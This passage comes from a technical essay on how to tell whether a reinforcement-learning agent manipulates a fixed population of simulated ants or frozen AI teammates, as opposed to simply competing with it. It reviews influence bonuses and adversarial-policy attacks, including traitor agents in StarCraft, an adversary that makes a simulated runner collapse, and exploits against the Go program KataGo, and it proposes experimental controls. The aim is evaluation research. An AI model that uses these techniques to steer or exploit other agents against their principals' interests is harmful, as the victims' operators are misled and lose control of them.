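P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

This probability was close to 1 for a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon and close to 0 for one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might well have said that the second triangle wanted to avoid walls.

A single ant is better described as a device that turns toward the strongest scent than as an agent with the goal of reaching food. Both descriptions predict much the same steps on a genuine trail. On a false trail, only the first predicts the ant's path, unless the observer also credits the ant with a mistaken belief.

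A colony is harder to predict from its rules because that means simulating 500 ants, and a short statement of its goal may do nearly as well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that it may be unreasonable to describe a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, yet that goal can predict the colony's behaviour very well. According to *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, trail-laying insects reinforce the trails to better foraging sites more strongly, so the colony chooses between sites without any individual needing to visit more than one. Colonies can even choose more consistently than individuals do, as *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites experiments in which decoy options swayed single ants but not colonies.

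Under the intentional stance, a colony's goal can therefore change while its ants stay the same. If "it gathers at the bare patch" starts to predict the colony better than "it brings food home", an observer has reason to switch descriptions, even though the scent rule still describes each ant best.

*Discovering Agents* sets a stricter criterion, that a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A scripted ant does not meet it, and neither does a fixed colony. The colony can move its foragers when a roomier feeder appears, but it does so by applying the same rules to new conditions. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can take into account when it settles on a policy from changes that come afterwards, and for a fixed colony every change comes afterwards. If food vanished as soon as an ant unloaded it, the colony would go on foraging, because nothing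 in the simulated ants' rules depends on how much food the nest contains.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group whose members' rules never adapt is not an agent in any non-trivial sense, provided that the group-level description is accurate and preserves every distinction among the things the group responds to. The qualifier "non-trivial" is needed because anything can count as maximising a reward that never varies. A description of the ant colony that omits the pheromone on the ground may not meet the theorem's conditions, in which case the theorem doesn't settle whether the colony is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also warn that the level of detail in a model can affect whether it contains an agent.

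### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. A system is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising that outcome predicts its choices better than random guessing does. For a single choice among n options, the score is

score = max over q of E[log q(choice) − log(1/n)]

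Here q ranges over model policies. For each achievable level of success, there is one model policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. E is the average over the system's actual choices. In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

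The same arithmetic applies to an ant at a fork. Suppose the food is equally likely to be on either side, with 30 units of scent on the food side and 20 on the other. The ant goes to the food with probability 0.66 and scores only 0.05. Once the colony has raised the scent on the food side to 200 units, the probability is 0.985 and the score is 0.62. The ant's rule has not changed, so most of its apparent determination to reach food comes from the trail laid by the other ants.

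The score also depends on which outcome the experimenter chooses. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any outcome that a system's choices cannot affect. A loaded ant's marks do not affect the food it is already carrying, so its marking scores zero for that outcome, but the same marking can score well above zero for the colony's total intake. Scores add up over choices, so a fair comparison between an ant and a colony needs the average score per choice. For example, five hundred ants that each choose once and score 0.62 have a joint score of about 310.

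In its standard form, the measure scores reliable avoidance as highly as reliable pursuit. If the learner has laid a false trail of 200 units on the wrong side, the ant reaches food with probability 0.015, but its score toward food is again 0.62. MacDermott and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to make the score negative when the system does worse than chance. They also found that an optimal policy's score fell when they enlarged its goal from one square of a grid to as many as four, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of optimisation. That is a good reason to give the learner a small target that few ants would reach by accident.

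Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. Part of their argument concerns agents that reason about each other, like two mice racing for the same cheese, where each one's best move depends on the other's. Scripted ants don't reason about the learner, so this problem doesn't arise in an experiment with them, but the objection about how finely to specify a goal still applies. An ant on a trail might be heading for food, for scent or for the left-hand end of the track, and if its behaviour fits all three, the experimenter can't tell which goal it has. Moving the food and the scent independently can separate these goals. But the experimenter still has to choose which candidate goals to consider, and the score depends on that choice.

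Researchers can run the experiment without settling whether the colony really has a goal. They need only ascribe a goal to it and record which outcomes its behaviour promotes with and without the learner.

### Counting, timing and inferring

Units delivered to each site are the most direct measure of the ascribed goal. A bare target has nothing to collect, so the experimenter also has to count arrivals. Even at a feeder, arrivals alone will overstate how much food the colony is collecting if ants find it crowded and leave empty. Grüter and colleagues counted the ants feeding, the ants leaving full, the ants leaving empty, and the number of times ants laid pheromone on each branch.

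Time spent in each region is easy to record and works for any kind of target, but it doesn't distinguish an ant that is lost or stuck from one that keeps coming back. Ants also spend more idle time in a large region than in a small one. The measure means little unless it is compared with the time ants spend in the same region when no learner is present.

A more ambitious approach is to infer a reward function from the colony's behaviour before and after the learner arrives. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward that the observed behaviour would maximise. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (2016) that the method is feasible for large groups of identical agents. Because all members share one policy, the method only has to infer a single reward for a typical member, based on what that member can observe nearby.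 The researchers tested it on two standard models, one of them a simulated flock, and agents newly trained on the inferred rewards reproduced the original group behaviour.

For a manipulated colony, the inferred reward would depend on which features it can use. A reward based on nearby scent should stay the same after the learner arrives, because the ants' rules don't change. A reward based on places would shift from the food to the learner's target. Both results would be correct, but an experimenter who reports only one will seem to have found a change of goal with the place-based reward and no change with the scent-based one.

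Inferred rewards are also ambiguous because many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that data from sufficiently different environments guarantee a reward that carries over to new environments, even if the data do not identify the reward completely. For ants, that would mean recording the colony in several layouts and checking whether the inferred reward predicts the colony's behaviour in another layout.

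Some methods for inferring a reward let it change partway through. When the triangle in Orseau and colleagues' grid headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, an explanation that allowed for a switch fitted far better than either a fixed goal or a device. However, according to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward that may vary over time can be ambiguous at every step. An inferred switch at the moment the learner arrives is useful supporting evidence, but counts of arrivals and deliveries are easier to check.

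### Why a fall in intake is not enough

Suppose a colony makes 1,000 foraging trips in a run. There is one food site and two bare patches at the same distance from the nest. One patch is the learner's target, and the other is for comparison. An ant that finds food brings home one unit. The table gives invented results for a run without a learner and for runs with three different learners.

| Learner | Trips to food site | Trips to target | Trips to comparison patch | Trips that end elsewhere | Units delivered |
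|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 800 |
| Carries off food | 800 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 500 |
| Scatters scent everywhere | 500 | 120 | 120 | 260 | 500 |
| Lays a trail to the target | 500 | 320 | 20 | 160 | 500 |

All three learners cut the colony's intake from 800 to 500, so the fall shows only that the colony is doing worse at its ascribed goal. When the learner carries off food, the ants go exactly where they went before, and 300 of them find nothing.

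Counting arrivals at the target exposes the thief but not the learner that scatters scent. Its target receives six times as many ants as before, and a learner with a point for each arrival would earn six times the reward. The comparison patch gained just as many, however, because the ants are wandering. A simple measure of redirection subtracts that gain:

redirection = [(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)] / N

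T is the number of trips to the target, C is the number of trips to the comparison patch, and N is the number of trips. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark runs with and without the learner. The thief and the learner that scatters scent both score 0, and the learner that lays a trail scores 0.30.

This calculation needs at least three places. On a T-shaped track with food at one end and the target at the other, an ant that avoids the food and keeps walking ends up at the target, so driving ants away from the food looks the same as attracting them to the target. The two patches should also swap roles in half of the runs, in case the ants favour one side. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly changes the layout of a grid, without making the task harder, to check that an agent's behaviour follows the goal.

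Ants in one run follow each other's trails, so 1,000 trips provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent observations would. Grüter and colleagues allowed for this when analysing their real colonies, and they ran their simulation 30 times at each setting. Results should also be reported for each run, because colonies tend to settle on one option. An average of 30 per cent of trips to the target could mean that the learner drew a similar share of the ants in every run, or that it drew almost the whole colony in three runs out of ten and failed in the rest.

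## Training the learner

Because the population never changes, an experimenter can train the learner with any standard single-agent method. At first the learner's policy, usually a neural network, gives every action roughly the same probability, so the learner moves and drops scent at random. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm makes an action slightly more likely if the reward that followed it was higher than predicted. The learner could come to lay a false trail, steal food or block a path this way, so the conclusions an experimenter can draw from a successful run depend largely on which outcomes were rewarded.

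### Three kinds of reward

The strongest evidence comes from a learner rewarded only for its own gain. In the earlier example with crumbs, the learner scored for each crumb that reached a spot, whoever carried it. That reward doesn't refer to ants, and the learner could have hauled the crumbs itself. If it lays scent instead, it has discovered that steering ants earns reward. Giving the learner a point for each ant that reaches a bare patch rules out hauling, but it also specifies where the ants should go. The learner still has to discover how to bring them there, so this reward can show that a colony is steerable, but not that a learner would steer it if it had other ways to score. An experimenter could start with the arrival reward to find out whether steering works at all, then retrain the learner with the crumb reward.

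Many studies reward the learner for the population's loss. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. The bystanders had no part in the victims' task and earned reward for harming or delaying the victims. The victims' win rate fell from 95 to 8 per cent in a battle between two squads of eight marines, and from 100 to 12 per cent on a simulated highway. These win rates don't show whether the bystanders misled the victims or got in their way.

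A colony can fail in far more ways than it can serve any particular goal, so a learner rewarded for the colony's failure will usually find a way to disrupt it. This reward also makes redirection harder to distinguish from disruption, because any failure of the colony achieves the learner's goal.

The remaining option is to add a bonus for influencing the population or for getting it to do something specific. Such a bonus speeds up learning and can show how far the population can be steered, but it cannot show that steering emerges from ordinary reward, because it rewards steering directly.

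### Rewarding influence itself

The best-known influence bonus comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earns its usual reward plus a bonus for each other agent whose choice it affects:

bonus = KL[ p(v | a, s) ‖ p(v | s) ]

Here, a is the influencer's action, v is the other agent's action, and s is the situation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same. The method computes p(v | s) by averaging the responses to the other actions that the influencer might have taken, weighted by how likely each action was.

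At the even fork from the earlier example, 10 units of scent from the learner raise an ant's chance of going left from 0.50 to 0.66. If the learner drops scent half the time, the average chance is 0.58. Its bonus is about 0.013 whether or not it drops scent, because both choices move the ant's chance equally far from the average. The bonus therefore doesn't depend on which way the ant goes. A learner that always drops scent gets no bonus, even if it maintains a perfect false trail, because the average then equals the actual response.

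Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games in which agents gather apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Groups with the bonus collected more in both. In one game, an influencer learned to move only when it was chasing an apple and otherwise stand still, so a neighbour could tell from its movements that there were apples out of the neighbour's view. The researchers accept that an agent might also influence others uncooperatively, but they argue that this should not happen when the influence goes through messages, because listeners trained on their own reward can ignore messages that don't help them. In support, they found that agents that were influenced more tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

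That argument holds only if the listeners can learn. Scripted ants can't learn to ignore a trail that leads nowhere, so in a fixed colony the same bonus would reward false trails as readily as true ones. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that agents receive the bonus whether or not anybody benefits. The agents in that paper instead maximise control over their own future states and treat other agents as interference.

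The bonus of Jaques and colleagues fits the mediation condition better than the one in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), because it counts only changes in what the other agent chooses. The 2023 bonus rewards an agent for its effect on another agent's next state, which would include pushing that agent aside.

### Adversarial Minority Influence

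In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues adapted the influence bonus to victims that cannot change. They trained teams of cooperating agents, froze them, and let a learner take over one member of each team. The learner has no access to the victims' networks, so the method trains a separate network to predict each victim's next action.

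Averaged over many situations, the bonus of Jaques and colleagues equals the mutual information between two agents' actions, which is how much one action reveals about the other. Li and colleagues split it into two parts:

I(a; v | s) = H(v | s) − H(v | s, a)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The term −H(v | s, a) is highest when the learner's action leaves no doubt about what the victim will do next. Li and colleagues call this term majority influence, because a learner can raise it by adapting to its victims. For example, if the learner steps left whenever an ant is about to turn left anyway, its steps predict the ant's turns without causing them. A learner can change its own policy more easily than its victims' behavior, so Li and colleagues expect it to take this shortcut, and they discard the term. The shortcut works only if s omits something the victim responds to. Otherwise,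 the learner's action could improve the prediction only by affecting the victim. Such omissions are common when victims remember earlier steps.

The experiments support dropping the term. When the researchers used ordinary mutual information as the bonus, the learner often did worse than with no bonus, and a larger bonus reduced its performance further.

The term that remains, H(v | s), is what Li and colleagues call minority influence. It is highest when the victim is equally likely to take any action, so on its own it rewards confusion. At the even fork, the ant's entropy is already at its maximum of 0.69. A learner that always drops scent on the left lowers it to 0.64, and would lose reward for steering the ant successfully. Li and colleagues therefore replaced "equally likely" with a target action for each victim. For agents that choose among separate actions, the new bonus is

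bonus = −Σ | p(v | s) − target(v) |

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions, and target(v) is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. If the target is "left", the bonus is −1.00 without scent and −0.68 with it, so the learner now gains from steering.

At each step of training, a second trained agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", sees the whole state of the game and picks a target action for each victim. It earns the learner's basic reward, so it learns to pick actions that would hurt the team if the learner could bring them about. Its choices are more random for victims that are hard to influence. The learner earns its basic reward plus the bonus weighted by λ. Once trained, the learner acts alone on what it can observe.

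The researchers compared their method with four others. Gleave and colleagues' method uses only the basic reward, two others refine that method, and the fourth is an attack designed for cooperating teams. They tested the methods on six StarCraft II battles and six tasks in multi-agent MuJoCo, a physics simulation in which each agent controls some of a body's joints and the team tries to move fast. Over five training runs per task, their learner did best in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of 10 units against 11, it drew some teammates back so that the team arrived in two groups, and the teammates then spread their fire over many enemies.

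Another test of the method used ten small e-puck2 robots that had learned to gather in one place. The learner controlled one robot and was rewarded for the distances between robots. In ten physical trials per method, its average score was 5.43 higher than that of the best alternative, a statistically significant difference. Photographs of the final positions show that, under the other methods, the learner's robot moved away and the rest gathered as usual. Under the new method, one of the nine other robots joined the learner's robot instead of the group.

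That robot is the study's best evidence of manipulation. It was still gathering, as its policy dictated, but in the wrong place. Losing a teammate cannot explain this, because the group also lost a teammate under the other methods. The simulated results are harder to interpret. In MuJoCo, one badly controlled joint would slow the body even if the other joints never reacted. In StarCraft, the learner earned reward for losses on its own side and eventually moved close to the enemy to get itself killed, which it could do without any response from its teammates. Peng and colleagues object that the study does not separate the learner's influence from the loss of an ally. In their own experiments, making one team member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply.

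The study meets the cost condition throughout. It probably meets mediation for the lured robot, though nobody measured the share. Redirection is doubtful because each objective was nearly the opposite of the team's. The study did not test target dependence, but the basic reward could be almost anything, so the same method could train one learner to gather robots in the north corner and another to gather them in the south.

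### Traitors and curiosity

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of the missing ally in *CuDA2* by adding learners to a complete team. They trained six or eight StarCraft marines to beat an equal number of enemies, froze the marines' policies, and added one, two or three "traitors" to their side. A traitor can only move, bump into its teammates and position itself where they will see it. It cannot shoot them or directly alter their observations.

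The researchers call this a Traitor Markov Decision Process, an ordinary Markov decision process with two rules for choosing actions, the victims' fixed policy and the traitors' trainable one. The traitors' reward is the negative of the victims' reward. Since the victims score for damaging enemies, the traitors do best when the enemy stays unharmed.

An untrained traitor learns little from this reward because it can rarely tell which of its movements spoiled a battle. Chen and colleagues therefore added a curiosity bonus for getting the victims into unfamiliar positions. The bonus uses two neural networks that receive the victims' coordinates. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output. The second network's error, N, is small for positions common in its training and large for new ones, so N measures novelty. The researchers first trained this network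 on battles in which the traitors moved at random, so that positions common in those battles would earn only a small bonus.

A plain novelty bonus could distract traitors from winning battles for the enemy. Chen and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the change in novelty:

bonus = γ · N(next state) − N(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. If novelty starts at 2, rises to 7, falls to 3 and is set to 0 when the battle ends, the bonuses without discounting are 5, −4 and −3, which add up to −2. The bonuses on any other route from the same start would also add up to −2, so the bonus helps traitors explore without changing which policy is best. Li and colleagues' bonus has no such guarantee, and in their tests performance rose with λ only up to a point.

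CuDA2 compared traitors trained with the curiosity bonus to traitors trained without it, traitors that moved at random, and traitors that stood still. Before any traitor joined, the six marines won nearly all their battles. The curious traitors lowered the marines' win rate the most under all three training algorithms used. Their advantage over traitors trained without the bonus was clearest when there were two or three traitors. Traitors trained without the bonus tended to run away, while the curious ones bumped into their teammates at the start and then moved back and forth at the edge of the teammates' field of view.

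The motionless and random traitors are much like sham learners. They show that an extra body on the team, or random jostling, does not account for the whole effect, but not how much of the rest comes from collisions and how much from what the victims see. A collision can knock a marine out of formation whatever the marine's policy, while a traitor pacing at the edge of its view can matter only if the marine reacts. So the study meets the cost condition but leaves mediation open. It does not test target dependence, and its reward cannot distinguish redirection from disruption.

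Later studies have extended these attacks to new settings but still mostly reward the attacker for making the victims fail. Peng and colleagues use bystanders that belong to neither side, so none of the victims' allies is removed or turned against them. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers large populations in which each victim responds to an average over all agents, including attackers, so attackers can do harm by shifting that average. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to design the attacker's reward and concentrates on moments when a mistake by the victim would matter most. Anyone using that approach would have to save every version of the reward, since the language model might include a reward for steering in one of them.

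### Exploration and delay

A learner acting at random will rarely lay a complete false trail. If it walks straight along a branch of 20 squares and has an even chance of marking each one, it will mark all 20 about once in a million attempts. A trail with a few gaps may still work, since an ant that loses the scent steps at random and may find it again, but most early attempts will earn no reward. Starting with the target near the ants' usual route and moving it farther away as the learner improves would let the learner earn some reward early on.

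Better exploration doesn't necessarily lead to manipulation. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) returned to the game in which an opponent tries to stop a simulated runner. They argue that earlier methods explored poorly because they only added random noise to the attacker's actions. Their learner earned bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations and stopped the runner in 83.91 per cent of games, more often than their version of Gleave and colleagues' opponent. But it won by learning to block the runner, which is ordinary competition. The earlier opponent's collapse on the ground, which worked by affecting what the runner perceived, may have resulted partly from limited exploration.

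Delayed rewards can also push a learner toward competition. With a discount factor of γ per step, a point that arrives after t steps is worth γ^t now. Suppose the learner can earn one point after 40 steps by carrying a crumb, or five points after 400 steps by laying a trail.

| Discount factor | Value of carrying the crumb | Value of laying the trail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 3.35 |

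With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is to carry the crumb and ignore the ants. Li and colleagues used that value in their StarCraft battles, which last at most 150 steps, but a single foraging trip in Grüter and colleagues' ant model takes about 200. An experimenter who copied the setting might conclude that learners don't manipulate colonies, when the discount factor had made manipulation less rewarding than carrying the crumb. With a higher discount factor, each action's return includes more events that the action did not cause, so training needs more runs to average them out.

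An influence bonus can also be adjusted for delay. The bonus in Li and colleagues' method looks only one time step ahead. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses a longer window in a cooperative cooking game, rewarding an agent if its action makes a teammate more likely to take a particular useful step at any point in the next K time steps. If K were at least 30, the window would include an ant that meets a mark 30 time steps after the learner left it.

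Sheng and Paleja then train another agent with frozen partners, and part of its reward is explicitly for steering the team. A separate network estimates how closely the team's recent play resembles that of each team in a reference collection, and the agent earns a bonus when the play becomes more like that of the better teams. The bonus is never negative, so the agent could keep collecting it by repeatedly improving the team's play and letting it slip back. A bonus for ants that step onto the target trail would have the same flaw if the learner lost nothing when they left. Sheng and Paleja's agent shares its partners' objective, so under the working test it guides them rather than manipulating them.

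### Partial views and unfamiliar populations

The learner should see no more of the world than an ant does, or its success may come from better information. But a learner that sees only nearby squares can't observe most of the effects of its marks. Li and colleagues use the full state of the game during training, while the learner itself chooses actions from its own history of observations. For ants, the network that estimates future reward could be given the scent in every square during training, while the learner would still see only nearby squares.

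Peng and colleagues use even less information, since their attackers learn the result only at the end of each episode. A network with memory uses the attackers' observations to assign a reward to each step, and is trained until these rewards add up to the final result. In the battle between squads of eight marines, two attackers needed 2 million training episodes with this method and 18 million with a conventional reward. The assigned rewards can be wrong, so the experimenter should judge the trained learner by counting where the ants went.

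A learner that trains with only one colony may also exploit a peculiarity of that colony, such as ants that always turn left when scents are equal. It would still be manipulating that colony, but the result would be weak evidence about others. The experimenter can guard against this by varying the ants' sensitivity, the layout and the starting positions during training, then testing the learner on combinations it has never encountered.

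Sheng and Paleja similarly trained an agent with a varied pool of simulated teams, then had it play with unfamiliar ones. With partners run by the language model GPT-5-mini, it scored 186.9 on average, against 158.6 for the best alternative. They also tested it with 30 people. In one kitchen, pairs of one person and the agent scored 251.4, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 when the same people played with two other agents. The improvement was not statistically significant in every kitchen, so even varied training did not guarantee an advantage with new partners.

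## Controls that rule out ordinary competition

A learner that succeeds with unfamiliar colonies may still be winning by ordinary competition, since taking food before the ants arrive works against almost any colony. To find out how the learner wins, an experimenter changes one feature of the experiment at a time and checks whether the learner's advantage remains. Several of these controls can be misleading, so it is best to write down beforehand what result to expect under each explanation.

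### Hiding the learner

Masking hides the learner from the population and changes nothing else. A learner that wins by taking food or blocking other agents should do about as well when hidden, while one that wins because the agents react to perceiving it should lose its advantage.

The best example is Gleave and colleagues' game between a simulated runner and an opponent that has to stop it. The runner's network normally receives the positions of the opponent's joints. To create a "masked" runner, the researchers replaced these positions with fixed values from a typical starting position, so a collapsed opponent still appeared to be standing at the start. They did not change the opponents' policies.

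| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained adversary that never stands up | 86% | At most 1% |

Masking hurt the runner against a normal opponent, because a runner benefits from seeing where a blocker is, but it almost completely protected the runner against the trained adversary. The same masked runner faced both opponents, so masking can't simply have made it a better runner. The adversary must have been winning because of what the runner saw.

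An opponent's unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the runner falls over. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move, and both won less than 1 per cent of games. Yet across the games in the study, random opponents produced activity inside the victims' networks that was nearly as unusual as the activity produced by trained adversaries. Unfamiliarity might explain more in a penalty shoot-out from the same study, where random and motionless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 per cent of the time. A goalkeeper there wins whenever the kicker misses, so an experimenter should compare a trained goalkeeper's win rate with that figure rather than with zero.

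In a colony, the program can store the learner's scent in a separate layer that the learner can read and the ants cannot. This also helps measure mediation by showing how much the learner would earn if the ants chose as they would have without its scent. The earlier example with crumbs assumed that amount was known. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines a related quantity for long sequences of decisions, the part of an action's effect on an outcome that passes through a chosen set of agents.

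The experimenter has to hide the learner's marks without hiding the ants' own, because a colony that can't smell anything will fail whatever the learner does. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides parts of what agents observe during training to make them more robust, but hiding too much was so disruptive that they learned worse policies.

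Masking the learner's scent also tests only the policy it already has. A learner that fails when masked might have learned to steal very well if its scent had been hidden during training. Retraining it under that condition would show how much it could gain by competition alone.

### Feints and confusion

Masking can show that perception matters, but not that the population has begun to work toward what the learner is rewarded for. A footballer's feint, such as leaning left before running right, would pass the masking test because it wouldn't work on a blindfolded defender. Yet feints are part of ordinary competition. The defender moves out of the way and does nothing further for the attacker, like the ants that fled from alarm scent in an earlier example.

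The runner does even less for its opponent than the defender does. It falls over and pursues no new goal. The fall benefits the opponent only because the opponent is rewarded when the runner fails, so the score can't show whether the runner was redirected or only disrupted. By the working test, the study provides strong evidence of mediation and cost but does not establish redirection.

An adversary may confuse its victim more easily when it controls more of the victim's input. Gleave and colleagues compared sumo between humanoid bodies, where the victim observes 24 numbers describing the adversary's joint positions, with sumo between four-legged bodies, where it observes 15. Adversaries won much less often in the four-legged version, although the bodies differ in other ways too. An ant that compares scent on three squares receives only three numbers, and the experimenter knows how it responds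 to every combination. A learner therefore has far fewer ways to confuse the ant, which makes steering easier to recognise.

### Silencing the learner

Silencing removes the learner's ability to signal without changing the population's senses, as when an experimenter switches off communication in a robot team. A silenced learner in a colony can still walk, carry food and get in the way, but it cannot lay scent, so anything it still gains must come from something other than laying scent.

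Silencing the learner may also remove marks that it needs for itself. A learner that steals food might follow its own earlier trail back to the source. When silenced, it would get lost and steal less, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had been misleading the ants. Masking avoids this mistake because it hides the scent only from the ants, so the learner can still read its own trail. If silencing reduces the learner's gain but masking does not, the scent was helping the learner to navigate.

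Silencing also requires a signal that the experimenter can switch off separately. The runner's opponent had no such signal, because its posture was what confused the runner. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* has the same problem. Its attacker can influence the victim only through ordinary actions, and removing those would also remove the attacker's ability to compete.

### A sham of equal strength

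A sham learner has the learner's body and signal strength but not its trained policy. It rules out the explanation that any extra agent or scent would have had the same effect. If the learner's scent is stronger than an ant's, the sham's must be equally strong.

The sham should also intervene as often as the learner does. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) does this for an adversary that learns when to remove some of a player's available actions in small poker games. The matched control removes actions in the same number of situations but chooses them at random. If the adversary does more damage than this control, it must be choosing more damaging situations.

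Even if a sham deposits exactly as much scent as the learner, the comparison may not be fair. Suppose a learner drops 200 marks of 60 units each along a branch of 20 squares. Ignoring evaporation, each square receives 600 units. A sham that scatters the same 200 marks over 400 squares averages only 30 units per square. The learner may attract more ants than this sham only because a continuous trail attracts more ants than scattered scent. A stricter sham would lay an equally strong trail to a place chosen at random. To beat that sham, the learner has to lead the ants somewhere that earns it reward.

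A hand-written attack is another useful comparison. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They also wrote several simple attacks by hand. One of these won almost half its games as white against the ordinary program. None worked well against a version with a small repair, but the best trained adversary still beat that version, so it had learned something more sophisticated than the simple attacks. If a hand-written program that walks back and forth laying scent redirected a colony as well as a trained learner did, the colony would still have been redirected, but there would be little evidence that learning added anything.

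### Replaying recorded actions

The experimenter can record every step and scent mark the learner makes in one run, then replay them in another run with the same layout but different random choices by the ants. The replay keeps the learner's route, timing and amount of scent, and removes only its ability to react to what the ants are doing.

If the recording attracts as many ants as the learner did, a fixed trail is enough to steer the colony. If it attracts fewer, the learner's reactions mattered, perhaps because it went back to strengthen the trail whenever ants began to leave it. The replay uses new runs with different random choices because repeating the original choices would also repeat any lucky coincidence.

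Replay alone can't distinguish manipulation from competition. A false trail may still work when replayed from a recording, while a thief that snatches crumbs just ahead of individual ants will fail because the ants are no longer where they were. An experimenter who took dependence on the ants' behaviour as proof of manipulation would therefore get both cases wrong. Combining replay with masking helps, because the recorded trail should stop attracting ants when they can't smell it, but hiding the scent would make no difference to a recorded thief.

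In Go, the adversary's strategy did not depend on one exact sequence of moves, since a person could carry it out in new games. An expert player on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without help from a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

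### Changing the target

For this control, the experimenter trains another learner in the same way but rewards it for a different destination. The colony, the layout and the learner's abilities stay the same. If the ants' destination changes with the reward, neither a natural preference of the colony nor a trail the learner would lay regardless of its reward can explain where they go.

Suppose a colony makes 1,000 trips in each run and there are two bare patches, A and B. These numbers are invented.

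| Learner's target | Trips to A | Trips to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 320 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 280 |

Each patch receives 260 more trips when it is the target than when the other patch is. The target shift is the average of these two differences divided by 1,000, or 0.26. A learner that always laid its trail to A would send 320 ants there in both rows, so its target shift would be 0.

Learners can differ because of chance in training, so the experimenter needs several learners for each target. The patches should also be equally easy to reach. If B is twice as far from the nest as A, a learner using the method that succeeded at A may fail at B because the task is harder.

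Competition can also pass the test for target dependence. A learner that blocks paths will block a different path when its target moves, and the ants will end up somewhere else. The working test therefore requires mediation as well as target dependence, and the experimenter should hide the learner's scent for both targets.

Applying this control to the runner would require changing the game, because the adversary had only one objective. An experimenter could train one opponent to make the runner finish near the left edge of the track and another to make it finish near the right. If both succeeded, but failed when the runner couldn't see them, that would be evidence of steering. An opponent that could only make the runner fall over would fail at both tasks.

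### Leaving nothing to compete for

An experimenter can also remove the competition. The food source refills after every visit, and the learner cannot pick up food, block the ants' path or take up room at the feeder. If ants still leave the food for a bare patch, theft and crowding cannot be the reason.

However, removing the conflict can make the colony easier to influence. In Grüter and colleagues' experiments, crowding removed the ants' bias toward one feeder. A learner might therefore succeed without crowding and fail in the original version. The experimenter should run both versions, each with and without the learner, and report whether the conclusion holds only where food and space are plentiful.

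Peng and colleagues' bystanders come close to this control, since they had no part in their victims' task. In a StarCraft duel between two marines, neutral marines cut the victim's win rate from 100 to 4 per cent. At a simulated road junction, neutral cars cut it from 72 to 28 per cent. These results demonstrate disruption by outsiders, and rivalry over the task can't explain them. But a neutral car can delay the car behind it just by taking up space on the road. The bystanders also earned reward for harming or delaying the victims, so the two sides' rewards still conflicted even though they weren't competing over the task.

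### Unseen populations and ordinary strength

Testing a learner on unfamiliar colonies is more useful for detecting reliance on one colony's peculiarities than for ruling out competition, because theft should transfer more easily than trickery. A learner can steal from any colony whose food it can reach and carry, but a false trail works only on ants that follow scent. Attacks learned against one victim are often narrow. In tests of language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) found that attackers trained against a fixed defender worked mainly against that defender and less well against others.

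So failing on a new colony doesn't rule out that the learner manipulated the old one, and a thief may succeed on every colony. Choosing new colonies that differ in how strongly their ants respond to scent makes the test more informative. If the learner works through scent, its gain should shrink as the ants' response weakens and vanish when they ignore scent. There is no reason to expect that pattern if the learner is a thief.

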